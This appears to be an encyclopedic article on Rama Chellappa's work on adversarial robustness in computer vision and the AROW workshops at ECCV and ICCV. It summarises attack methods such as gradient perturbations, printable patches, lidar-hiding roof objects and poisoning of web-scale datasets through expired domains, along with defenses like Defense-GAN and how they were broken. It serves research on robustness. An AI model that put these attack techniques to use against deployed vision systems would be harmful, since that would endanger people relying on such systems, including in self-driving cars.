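# Rama Chellappa and the Adversarial Robustness Workshops at Computer Vision Conferences

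## Adversarial attacks on vision systems and Chellappa's work on them before 2020

Adversarial Robustness in the Real World (AROW) was a series of four research workshops held from 2020 to 2023 alongside two leading computer vision conferences, the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). The workshops examined whether programs that recognize what is in an image still give the right answer when someone has tampered with the picture or the scene, or when an object is half hidden, oddly posed or in snow. Rama Chellappa, an electrical engineer who works on computer vision, helped organize the 2020 and 2022 workshops. By then he had co-written a well-known defense against such tampering, other researchers had broken much of it, and he had chaired a two-day meeting on the problem for the US intelligence community.

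Chellappa earned his doctorate at Purdue University in 1981 and spent the next ten years at the University of Southern California, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Sketches of Workshop Planning Committee* (2019). He moved to the University of Maryland in 1991 and to Johns Hopkins University, where he is a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, in 2020, according to his Academia Europaea profile, *Rama Chellappa*. He is best known for work on recognizing people by their faces and gait. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2023, as the University of Maryland reported in *Three Faculty Members Elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2023).

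### What an attacker does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. In the classic case, the alteration is too faint to see. The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change the image, often by setting a maximum change per pixel. The threat model specifies this budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and any defense, while a black-box attacker knows neither and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs.

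With a budget of ε on each pixel value, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here x is the image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, δ is the change, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A white-box attacker usually solves this by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change in each value affects J, then stepping in the direction that raises J, and repeating. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, moving every value by the full ε.

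An adversarial patch is a visible, printable pattern that covers part of a scene and makes a model fail. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) printed such patterns, put them next to ordinary objects and photographed them together. Classifiers labeled the photographs as the class the researchers had chosen in advance, whatever else was in the scene. The patch worked without being hidden or tailored to a particular photograph.

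Vision models can fail without an attacker when the data they process in use differs from their training data, for example because of new weather or viewpoints. This difference is called a distribution shift.

A small calculation shows why faint changes and patches are different threats. Take a linear classifier that reads a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Three color values per pixel make 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255, about 3 percent of the full range, raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

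$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

That flips the answer for any image whose score was within 4.7 of zero (slightly less in practice, since some values are already near 0 or 1). Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If the weights are all of equal size and the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.012. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument: in an image with enough pixels, many tiny changes add up to one large change in the output.

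If the attacker can instead change only a patch covering 5 percent of the values, roughly a 50-by-50 square, but without the 8/255 limit, about 7,500 values can each change by up to 1. The score can then move by up to about 7.5, but only if every value in the patch starts at the opposite extreme from its new value. Over a mid-gray background, the maximum is about 3.8. With the 8/255 limit, the same patch could move the score by only 0.24.

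So the patch attacker changes only a twentieth of the image but gets a comparable effect by making changes up to 32 times larger. A model trained to withstand changes of 8/255 has no particular protection against that, and a defense that finds and blanks out a suspicious square does nothing about a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Changing every pixel slightly is easy for someone who controls the image file, but *DPatch* (2018), a paper on patches that fool object detectors, calls it generally infeasible against webcams and autonomous vehicles. That slightly overstates the difficulty, since Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers under changed lighting and orientation. Still, a patch attacker needs only a printer and a place to stick the patch, and Chellappa's laboratory later developed a defense against patches.

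The arithmetic holds for linear classifiers but only loosely for the deep networks that vision systems use. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given image. The networks were markedly less linear in the directions that FGSM picks than in random ones. The arithmetic therefore explains how small changes can add up, but does not fully explain why real networks fail.

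### Defense-GAN

Chellappa's best-known work on defenses against adversarial attacks is *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), written while he was still at Maryland. The paper proposes cleaning each image before it reaches the classifier, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, while the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After enough rounds of training, G produces images that look like the training data.

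The defense works in this order:

1. The defender trains the GAN on clean images only. The classifier itself needs no change.
2. When an image x arrives, the program picks ten random starting values of z.
3. From each start it takes 200 small steps that shrink the squared difference between G(z) and x.
4. It takes the closest match, G(z*), and hands that to the classifier in place of x.

Because the generator had learned to draw only clean images, it was expected to reproduce a clean handwritten 7 almost exactly but not the attacker's noise, which would therefore drop out. A large difference between x and G(z*) can also signal an attack. The procedure does not depend on which attack produced the image. This was its main selling point over adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples and tends to protect mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

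The main tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the four classifiers. FGSM had a budget of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 in the worked example. At that budget, even people find some of the clothing images hard to identify. The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower and searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

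| Test | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, Defense-GAN | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box FGSM | 99.7 | 21.7 | 98.8 | 65.1 |
| MNIST, white-box Carlini-Wagner | 99.7 | 14.1 | 98.9 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, black-box FGSM | 99.7 | 63.4 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM | 93.4 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM | 93.5 | 51.3 | 58.6 | 73.9 |

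In a test of gender classification on celebrity faces, the four classifiers were 75 to 82 percent accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack with the defense, and roughly 5 percent accurate without it.

The defense's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. In one black-box test on MNIST, using a single random start instead of twenty cut accuracy under attack from about 95 percent to 53. More search steps helped up to a point, after which the generator began to reproduce some of the attacker's noise. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that GANs are hard to train and that a defender may struggle to choose these settings without knowing the attack. They were more confident about white-box attacks, because an attacker would have to compute a gradient back through all 200 steps of the search, which they expected to take a prohibitive amount of computation.

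### The attack on it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) undercut that expectation within the year. It examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them, including Defense-GAN, relied on what the paper named obfuscated gradients. Such a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist and can be found by other methods. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven. One of the six, which randomly resized and padded images, fell from 32.8 percent accuracy to zero. Its authors included Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, who later helped organize AROW.

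Athalye and colleagues partially broke the seventh defense, Defense-GAN. Their first clue came from the original results. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed eventually, yet the Carlini-Wagner attack had fooled the most vulnerable defended classifier only 30 percent of the time. They took this as a sign that the gradient was broken. The table above shows another warning sign from their list. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so black-box attacks should never do better. But on Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN kept 87.9 percent accuracy against the white-box attack and only 58.6 percent against the black-box one.

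They then attacked the idea behind Defense-GAN and its implementation separately. To test the idea, they searched the images the generator can produce for one that looked like the original digit but was misclassified. The search succeeded every time, with changes about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN always found the perfect match, it would return such an image unchanged and the classifier would get it wrong, so the idea does not protect against this attack.

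The actual program's 200 steps find only an approximate match, and the error was enough to make the specially built images fail. To attack this program, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally but computed the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged, which is roughly true because a cleaned image resembles the original. This lowered accuracy on MNIST to 55 percent.

The 55 percent and the 98.9 percent in the table come from different classifiers and different limits on the attacker, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the loss. It seems more damaging that the surviving 55 percent was a by-product of an imprecise search, since a better search might well have made the defense weaker.

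*Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, still cites Defense-GAN as a prominent defense of its type but notes that adversarial examples made with generative models may defeat it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents obfuscated gradients as a standard definition.

### The Berkeley workshop of December 2018

Chellappa and Athalye discussed this result in person a few months later. On December 11 and 12, 2018, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, held a workshop in Berkeley, California. Chellappa chaired its nine-member planning committee. The workshop was not connected to a vision conference. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for it, and an agency within that office had also funded Defense-GAN. According to the published proceedings, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems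 for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019), the sponsor wanted to know how far analysts could trust machine-generated intelligence products and what to do about adversaries who manipulate the inputs. The committee was responsible for organizing and convening the workshop and issued no findings of its own.

The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2019) lists sixteen talks on a range of subjects beyond adversarial examples. Michael Jordan spoke on statistics and computation, John Tsotsos on neuroscience, and Judy Hoffman on adapting models to new kinds of data. Matthew Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College covered doctored photographs and deepfakes.

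Athalye spoke on the first afternoon and argued that attacks were outpacing defenses. The National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019) records the exchange that followed. Chellappa suggested that Athalye revisit his conclusion that defenses were not robust, citing 55 percent accuracy on MNIST, the same accuracy Defense-GAN had kept under Athalye's attack. Chellappa wanted researchers to describe when systems work and when they fail. He also thought many of the problems would disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm.

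Chellappa was right that 55 percent accuracy is not zero, and most of the other defenses had fallen to zero or near it. But an undefended network reads clean MNIST digits with over 99 percent accuracy, and few people would call a system secure if it misreads nearly half of them under attack. Relying on a human examiner is reasonable for the forensic and intelligence work the sponsor had in mind, but much less so for a self-driving car, the example Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, used the next day. In the National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019), she described altered stop signs that a classifier can mistake for speed limit signs from various distances and angles. By her count, researchers had proposed more than 100 defenses in eighteen months, and none was sufficient.

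Chellappa was more guarded in his own talk that morning, which the National Academies' *Recent Trends in Machine Learning, Parts 1 and 2* (2019) summarizes. He called Defense-GAN only partially robust, said that no universal solution existed, and warned that methods developed on MNIST might not work for real vision problems. He asked for tests on harder tasks such as face verification. Much of the 2018 talk covered a related problem, distribution shift. Models trained on synthetic street scenes, including some from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, do poorly on photographs of real streets, and his group had used GANs to narrow the gap.

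Tom Goldstein, also of Maryland, questioned the popular explanation for adversarial examples. He had varied the number of pixels while keeping the type of image the same, and found that larger images were no easier to attack. The difficulty depended on how complex the images were. This is consistent with the worked example. If someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel four times, a linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the weight, and the attacker can change the classifier's output by no more than before. Adding pixels helps the attacker only if the sum of the weights also grows.

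Some participants also disagreed about incentives. One thought academia gave more credit to papers on attacks. Another replied that the bias favored defenses, and that journals and conferences had published many of them even though the solutions were weak.

### How a conference workshop works

At Berkeley, a sponsor set the task and the committee chose the speakers, but researchers themselves propose the workshops at the field's three leading conferences, ECCV, ICCV and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Some months before the conference, its workshop chairs call for proposals. A group of researchers responds with a short document that lists the topic, the organizers and the speakers they hope to get, along with a plan for a half or full day. The chairs accept some of the proposals and assign dates and rooms. The organizers then largely run their own event.

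The organizing committee chooses the theme, invites the speakers, writes the call for papers, recruits reviewers, finds money for any prizes and chairs the sessions. The program committee reads the submitted papers and recommends which to accept, usually on a tighter schedule than at the main conference. A workshop paper generally counts for less than a main-conference paper. Invited speakers choose which work to present, give their talks without review, and normally have no say in the rest of the program. One person can hold more than one of these roles. Organizing committees often include both junior researchers, who handle most of the correspondence, and senior ones, who provide advice, contacts and a recognizable name. The published list of organizers rarely shows who did what.

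## The first workshop, at ECCV 2020

The first AROW workshop took place on August 23, 2020, about nine weeks after a similar one at CVPR. The CVPR workshop, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2020), ran for a full day on June 19. According to its web page, it aimed to make models harder to attack and to use attacks to find where machine vision falls short of human vision. The nine invited talks included one on physical attacks on object detectors and one on detecting anomalies. DeepMind's best-paper prize went to a paper on reducing the computation needed for robustness training.

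CVPR's *Workshops Schedule* (2020) lists ten organizers. Four of them, Cihang Xie, Song Bai, Philip Torr and Alan Yuille, also organized AROW. The other six were Dawn Song, Xinyun Chen, Bo Li, Kaiming He, Fei-Fei Li and Luc Van Gool. Chellappa is not among the ten, but the schedule lists him as an organizer of two other workshops, the AI City Challenge and one on fair, data-efficient and trusted computer vision.

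Adam Kortylewski of Johns Hopkins emailed the first call for papers for AROW on April 16, two months before the CVPR workshop met in June, so AROW was not a response to that workshop. AROW's web page uses a template credited to the CVPR workshop.

### A wider idea of adversarial examples

The call, Kortylewski's *ECCV 2020* (2020), notes that small perturbations had already received great attention, then discusses what it calls real-world adversarial examples. These are objects that are partly hidden, in an unfamiliar pose, or in unfamiliar surroundings such as bad weather. A chair photographed from an odd angle counts as one if a person recognizes it and a model does not, even though nobody has altered the chair or the photo. Occlusion was already familiar to the organizers from CVPR, where Yuille spoke about defending against randomly placed objects that block the view. At ECCV it became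 part of the workshop's stated theme.

Under the wider definition, results depend more on which conditions the tester chooses. With a perturbation budget, researchers can state exactly how much change a model withstands, but snow and the angle of a chair have no equally natural limit.

The call also suggested a remedy, deep models with "structured internal representations", which might be more robust and able to explain their predictions. Kortylewski and Yuille had been working on such a model. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network designed from the start to handle partly hidden objects.

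### The committee and the papers

The call lists twelve organizers. Seven of them had also helped run the CVPR workshop, four as organizers and three on its program committee.

| Organizer | Affiliation in the call | Role at the CVPR workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Kortylewski | Johns Hopkins University | Program committee |
| Cihang Xie | Johns Hopkins University | Organizer |
| Song Bai | University of Oxford | Organizer |
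| Zhaowei Cai | Amazon | None listed |
| Yingwei Li | Johns Hopkins University | Program committee |
| Andrei Barbu | MIT | None listed |
| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | Program committee |
| Nuno Vasconcelos | University of California, San Diego | None listed |
| Andrea Vedaldi | University of Oxford | None listed |
| Philip Torr | University of Oxford | Organizer |
| Rama Chellappa | University of Maryland | None listed |
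| Alan Yuille | Johns Hopkins University | Organizer |

Chellappa's listed affiliation was correct in April but out of date by the time of the workshop. He was due to start at Johns Hopkins on August 1, according to the University of Maryland's *Chellappa Named College Park Professor by President Pines* (2020). That made him a colleague of Kortylewski, Xie, Li and Yuille three weeks before the event. The workshop's ECCV page lists Kortylewski and Xie as the contacts.

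ECCV 2020 was planned for Glasgow but moved online because of COVID-19 (Bartoli and Fusiello's *Computer Vision – ECCV 2020 Workshops* (2021)). The workshop's organizers moved the paper deadline from June 4 to July 10 and then to July 20. The 33 members of the program committee then had a week to write their reviews. In the call for papers, the organizers had promised each paper at least three reviews.

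The proceedings contain 14 long papers from the workshop, which the bibliography site dblp lists in *16th ECCV Workshops 2020* (2020). Their subjects include poisoned training data, deepfake detection, transparent patches and stickers on physical objects. Chellappa wrote none of them. To judge by their titles, none was mainly about occlusion or weather, and only the prize-winning paper by Hamdi and Ghanem was about unfamiliar viewpoints. The organizers had changed the theme, but most of the long papers did not yet reflect it. The workshop also accepted extended abstracts, which are not in the proceedings.

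### The invited talks

Chellappa was not among the nine people who gave invited talks. The April list of speakers included Matthias Bethge of Tübingen, and Kortylewski's *ECCV 2020 Workshop* (2020), a second call sent in June, added George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. Neither is on the final schedule, which instead has Brendel, also of Tübingen, and Alexander Robey, a co-author of Pappas.

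Brendel gave a talk whose title stated his thesis: "To Defend Against Adversarial Examples We Need to Understand Human Vision". The thesis has some force because the definition of an adversarial example depends on what a person would see. Yuille and Judy Hoffman of Georgia Tech gave more general talks on robustness.

Three speakers discussed self-driving cars or vision methods that such cars might use. Andreas Geiger of Tübingen spoke on "Attacking Optical Flow", also the title of a paper he had co-written (Ranjan, Janai et al., 2019). Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Geiger and his colleagues pasted a small patch into both frames and used about 32,000 frames of street video to adjust its pattern to reverse the direction of the estimated motion.

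The damage depended on the design of the network. FlowNetC compresses the image into a code and then expands it into a map of motion. A patch covering 0.1 percent of the image doubled its average error, from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and a patch covering 4.8 percent raised it to 95.3. PWC-Net estimates motion on a shrunken image and then refines the estimate at larger sizes. The larger patch raised its average error only from 11.0 to 12.5 pixels. A patch designed to work on several networks barely affected two classical methods that use no deep network.

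Later work narrowed the finding further. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) traces the attack to the aperture problem, an old difficulty in motion estimation. When a pattern is seen through a small window, it is often impossible to tell which way it is moving. In the scenes that *Detection Defenses* (2023) illustrates, every network except FlowNetC handles the patch correctly. The attack therefore seems to have exposed a weakness of particular designs more than a general flaw in optical flow networks.

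Raquel Urtasun of the University of Toronto spoke on attacks and robustness for self-driving. Her group had published an attack on lidar that spring. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, in which a detector then looks for cars. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a car when it sits on the roof:

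1. They started with a sphere made of 320 small triangles and shrank it to fit on a car roof.
2. They simulated the laser points that it would reflect and added these to real lidar scans.
3. They moved the corners of the triangles to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there.
4. They repeated this over thousands of cars, so that one shape would work on all of them.

The result hid 77 percent of the cars that the detector PIXOR had previously found, but only 32 percent of those found by PointRCNN, which works on individual points. A car counted as hidden if the detector drew no box around it or drew one that was too inaccurate.

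An ordinary couch on the roof hid 23 percent of the cars from the PIXOR detector. When the attacker could move each point on the couch's surface by up to 3 centimeters, the figure rose to 69 percent. The unaltered couch fits what the workshop meant by a real-world adversarial example, since a driver moving furniture could cause the failure by accident. Retraining the detector with random shapes on car roofs cut the original attack's success rate from 77 to 14 percent without reducing the detector's accuracy on ordinary scans.

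Tu and colleagues tested only simulated objects. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who spoke on secure learning for autonomous driving, had helped with a physical test. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that the lidar software of Baidu's Apollo driving system missed a 3D-printed object in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, so the printed shape explains only part of the failure. Such physical tests are still hard to compare. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues attribute poor reproducibility to inconsistent setups and hardware differences, and propose a common test procedure.

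Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan spoke on using generative models to create and interpret attacks. Lee and Li had both worked on *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which uses a generator to attack, in effect reversing the idea of Defense-GAN. It changes one feature of a face, such as hair color or expression, and blends the original and edited images until a face verification system misidentifies the person. The attack fooled a commercial verification service 67.7 percent of the time, although Qiu and colleagues had not queried the service while designing the attack. Chellappa had asked at Berkeley for robustness tests on face verification, and *SemanticAdv* provided one, though it tested an attack rather than a defense.

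Robey used a similar idea for training. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Robey, Hamed Hassani and Pappas replace the attacker's x + δ with G(x, δ), where G is a model of some natural change, such as snowfall, and δ sets its form and strength. The method searches for versions of each image that the classifier handles poorly and trains it on those. The paper's text in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports better accuracy than both ordinary training and training on small perturbations, under changes that included lighting, haze and snow. The method needs an accurate model of each change, so it helps less with conditions that nobody has modeled.

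Daniel Fremont of the University of California, Santa Cruz, spoke on formal scenarios, which are precise, machine-readable descriptions of a family of situations. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a car turning right as a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers could vary: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A program tried many combinations in simulation and checked each run against a written safety rule. The team then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the safe cases, 93.3 percent stayed safe. These percentages are rough, since they could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases. The scenario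 states exactly what may vary and by how much, which gives natural variation something close to a perturbation budget.

### The best paper: semantic robustness

NVIDIA sponsored the prizes. The best-paper award went to Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), for *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The two researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, left the pixels alone and moved the camera. They studied the function

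$$f(u)=C_z\big(R(S_z,\,u)\big)$$

Here S_z is a 3D computer model of an object of class z, such as a teapot, and u is the camera position, given as an angle around the object and an angle above it. R is a program that draws the object from that position, and C_z is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows an object of class z. Turning the camera slightly reduced the InceptionV3 network's confidence that one teapot was a teapot from 100 percent to almost zero. People in the laboratory recognized the teapot from every angle.

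Hamdi and Ghanem mapped f for 100 objects and four well-known networks, at about 4,000 camera positions per object. Some maps had small areas where the network failed, surrounded by positions where it was confident and right. They called these areas semantic traps. A tester who sampled only a few viewpoints could easily miss one.

Full maps quickly become impractical as variables are added. With eight variables instead of two, and 180 values for each, a map would need about 10¹⁸ images. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore started from a single viewpoint, drew a tiny box around it in the space of angles, and expanded it for as long as the network's confidence stayed high. The network's robustness score is the average size of the final box as a share of the whole space.

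The semantic robustness scores were 16.8 percent for ResNet50, 9.7 for VGG-11, 8.9 for AlexNet and 7.9 for InceptionV3. Yet InceptionV3 had the lowest error rate of the four on ordinary photographs, at 22.6 percent, compared with 23.9 for ResNet50 and 43.5 for AlexNet. Hamdi and Ghanem concluded that accuracy does not guarantee semantic robustness and that researchers should measure the two separately.

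The traps and the teapot support that conclusion well, but the ranking is less certain. Hamdi and Ghanem kept an object only if its average score from ResNet reached 0.1, which may have favored ResNet50. The program also checks the network only at the corners of the box and of a slightly larger one around it, so with two or more variables it can miss a trap as the box grows over it. The networks had learned from photographs but were tested on computer drawings, so some of the failures may reflect that difference rather than the viewpoint.

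Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged the maps of different networks. The networks shared some blind spots, which suggests a gap in ImageNet, the photo collection used to train all four. ImageNet may contain few photos of cups from certain angles.

### The runner-up: likelihood landscapes

Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscapes*, asked whether different defenses work for the same underlying reason. Hoffman was a co-author, and also received NVIDIA's Female Leader in Computer Vision award at the workshop. The paper relies on an earlier result that an ordinary classifier can double as a model of which images are likely:

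$$\log p(x)=\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}-\log Z$$

Here f_y(x) is the classifier's raw score for class y. Z is a constant that is impossible to compute in practice because it covers every possible image, but it cancels out when comparing two images. Lin and colleagues changed a test image slightly in random directions and plotted how the likelihood changed. For an ordinary network, the likelihood peaked sharply at the image. Adversarial training made the likelihood around the image much flatter, and stronger training flattened it further. They saw the same pattern with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes a network during training if small changes to the input cause large changes in its scores.

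If flatness explains why these defenses work, producing it directly should work too. Lin and colleagues tested this with a new penalty, AMSReg, which targets the slope of the likelihood itself. The table gives their results, as percent accuracy, for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and took only five gradient steps, so more steps might have lowered the accuracies in the last column.

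| Training | Flatness (nearer 0 is flatter) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −13,974 | 94.7 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | −1,055 | 85.3 | 57.5 |
| Jacobian regularization | −1,945 | 82.3 | 14.7 |
| AMSReg | −660 | 86.9 | 11.1 |

AMSReg gave the flattest landscape, but its accuracy under attack was only about a fifth of adversarial training's. The gap was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where AMSReg reached 46 percent and adversarial training 65 percent. Flatness in random directions is therefore not enough for robustness, which weakens the subtitle's claim of a "unifying principle behind many adversarial defenses". Lin and colleagues also examined only two kinds of defense, and they cite Defense-GAN but did not test it.

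The formula may explain part of the gap. Adding the same amount to every class score changes the likelihood but not the classifier's answer, so a network can have a flat likelihood while its answers still change easily.

Lin and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on direction. When they plotted the landscape along the FGSM direction, adversarial training had flattened it far more than either penalty had. Attackers choose their direction, so a slope that remains in that direction matters more than flatness everywhere else. Lin and colleagues left designing a penalty for those directions to future work.

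## The workshops at ICCV 2021 and ECCV 2022

The second AROW workshop was held at ICCV in October 2021 and kept the theme of the first. On its web page, the AROW workshop (2021) added style changes to the earlier examples of occlusion, viewpoint and weather, and invited work on explaining models as well as making them robust. RealAI, a Chinese AI security company, paid for a best-paper award, an honorable mention, a Female Leader in Computer Vision award and travel grants.

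The page lists Yingwei Li and Adam Kortylewski, both organizers in 2020, as contacts but does not name an organizing committee, so Chellappa's role in this edition is unconfirmed. He was not one of the eight invited speakers.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Title of talk |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Yuille | Johns Hopkins University | Adversarial Patches and Compositional Networks |
| Tomaso Poggio | MIT | Biologically-inspired Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks |
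| Raquel Urtasun | University of Toronto | Adversarial Robustness for Self-driving |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | Adversarial Robustness: An Update from the Trenches |
| Kate Saenko | Boston University | None listed |
| Cihang Xie | University of California, Santa Cruz | Not All Networks Are Born Equal for Robustness |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | Adversarial robustness vs. the real world |
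| Nicholas Carlini | Google | Adversarial Attacks That Matter |

The Computer Vision Foundation published 16 long papers from the workshop, none of them by Chellappa (CVF's *Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2021)). Judging by the titles, three were about optical or patch attacks and two were about improving models' performance on new kinds of images. As in 2020, no title mentions occlusion or weather.

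### Whether pixel-level robustness carries over

Much of the research on adversarial examples measures how well a model withstands small, bounded changes to its input. The titles of Schmidt's and Carlini's talks suggest that both speakers doubted that such tests show much about how a model performs in use.

They had already worked on the question together in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as adversarial perturbations, added noise and simulated weather, while others used unaltered photographs from new sources.

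Models that are more accurate on familiar photographs are usually more accurate on new ones too, so Taori and colleagues tested whether a model did better on new photographs than ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar ones. For example, if ordinary models that score 80 percent on familiar photographs typically score 69 on new ones, a specially trained model that scores 80 and 73 is 4 points more robust than expected. By this measure, models that were robust to synthetic changes were often little or no more robust to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped in several cases, but it did not close the gap in accuracy between familiar and new photographs.

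The best evidence on the other side is *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), in which Xie, Yuille and their co-authors trained networks on ordinary images and slightly perturbed copies. Earlier attempts to mix the two had tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Their networks kept separate statistics for each kind of image when rescaling internal signals, and after training used only the statistics for ordinary images. This raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5 to 85.2 percent on the standard ImageNet test. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs chosen because another network had misclassified them, accuracy rose from 37.7 to 44.7 percent.

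So training on tiny pixel changes can help a model with real photographs. That doesn't mean a model's score against pixel attacks predicts how it will do in use, and another paper by Xie and Yuille counts against this stronger claim. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares transformers with convolutional networks, an older design. ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* reports that transformers had no advantage in adversarial robustness but did better on images unlike their training data. Testing the two designs only with pixel attacks would have missed that difference.

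Carlini's title also raises the question of which attacks anyone would bother to carry out. In July 2022 he co-organized a week-long seminar on the security of machine learning at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" and "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" among the resulting papers. Carlini was lead author of the second, which describes an attack on large image collections that consist of web links. Some of the linked domains had expired, and for about $60 an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular collections. A test that perturbs finished images does not measure this threat, because the attacker changes the training data.

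Together, these papers show that a small-budget score is a poor guide to robustness in practice, though it still has some use because a fixed budget lets researchers repeat each other's tests.

### The 2021 best paper: how bad is a mistake?

The best-paper award went to Jeanneret, Perez and Arbelaez (2021), for *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*. Jeanneret and Arbelaez were at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, and Perez was at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the 2020 winners' institution. They kept the usual small perturbations but measured the damage differently. Ordinary accuracy gives equal weight to a surveillance system mistaking playing for running, which matters little, and mistaking robbing for running, which could be serious.

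The team measured severity on iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological family tree. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest branch shared by the true species and the predicted one. Confusing two species in the same genus counts as 1, in the same family as 2, in the same order as 3, and in the same class, such as two birds from different orders, as 4.

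Jeanneret and colleagues then designed three attacks that use the tree. One pushes the model only toward close relatives of the true species, and another only toward distant ones. The third tries to move the answer out of a whole branch b, such as an order, whose probability is the sum over its species:

$$P(b\mid x)=\sum_{i\in b}P(i\mid x)$$

The branch attack caused the worst errors. When it succeeded, the average mistake was 0.86 to 1.67 levels larger than under a standard attack, depending on the branch's height. But it succeeded less often, since the standard attack counts any wrong answer as a success.

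The proposed defense, CHAT, is a form of adversarial training that starts with broad categories. The network first learns to separate three kingdoms, then phyla, classes, orders, families, genera and species. At each step, every new category starts with its parent's weights, so training on bird species builds on what the network has already learned about birds. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under a standard 50-step attack.

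| Budget | CHAT | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Average mistake, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | No | 31.4 | 12.3 | 3.20 |
| 4/255 | Yes | 32.8 | 13.4 | 3.06 |
| 6/255 | No | 24.9 | 7.1 | 3.44 |
| 6/255 | Yes | 27.2 | 8.3 | 3.29 |
| 8/255 | No | 19.7 | 4.3 | 3.71 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 23.3 | 6.1 | 3.49 |

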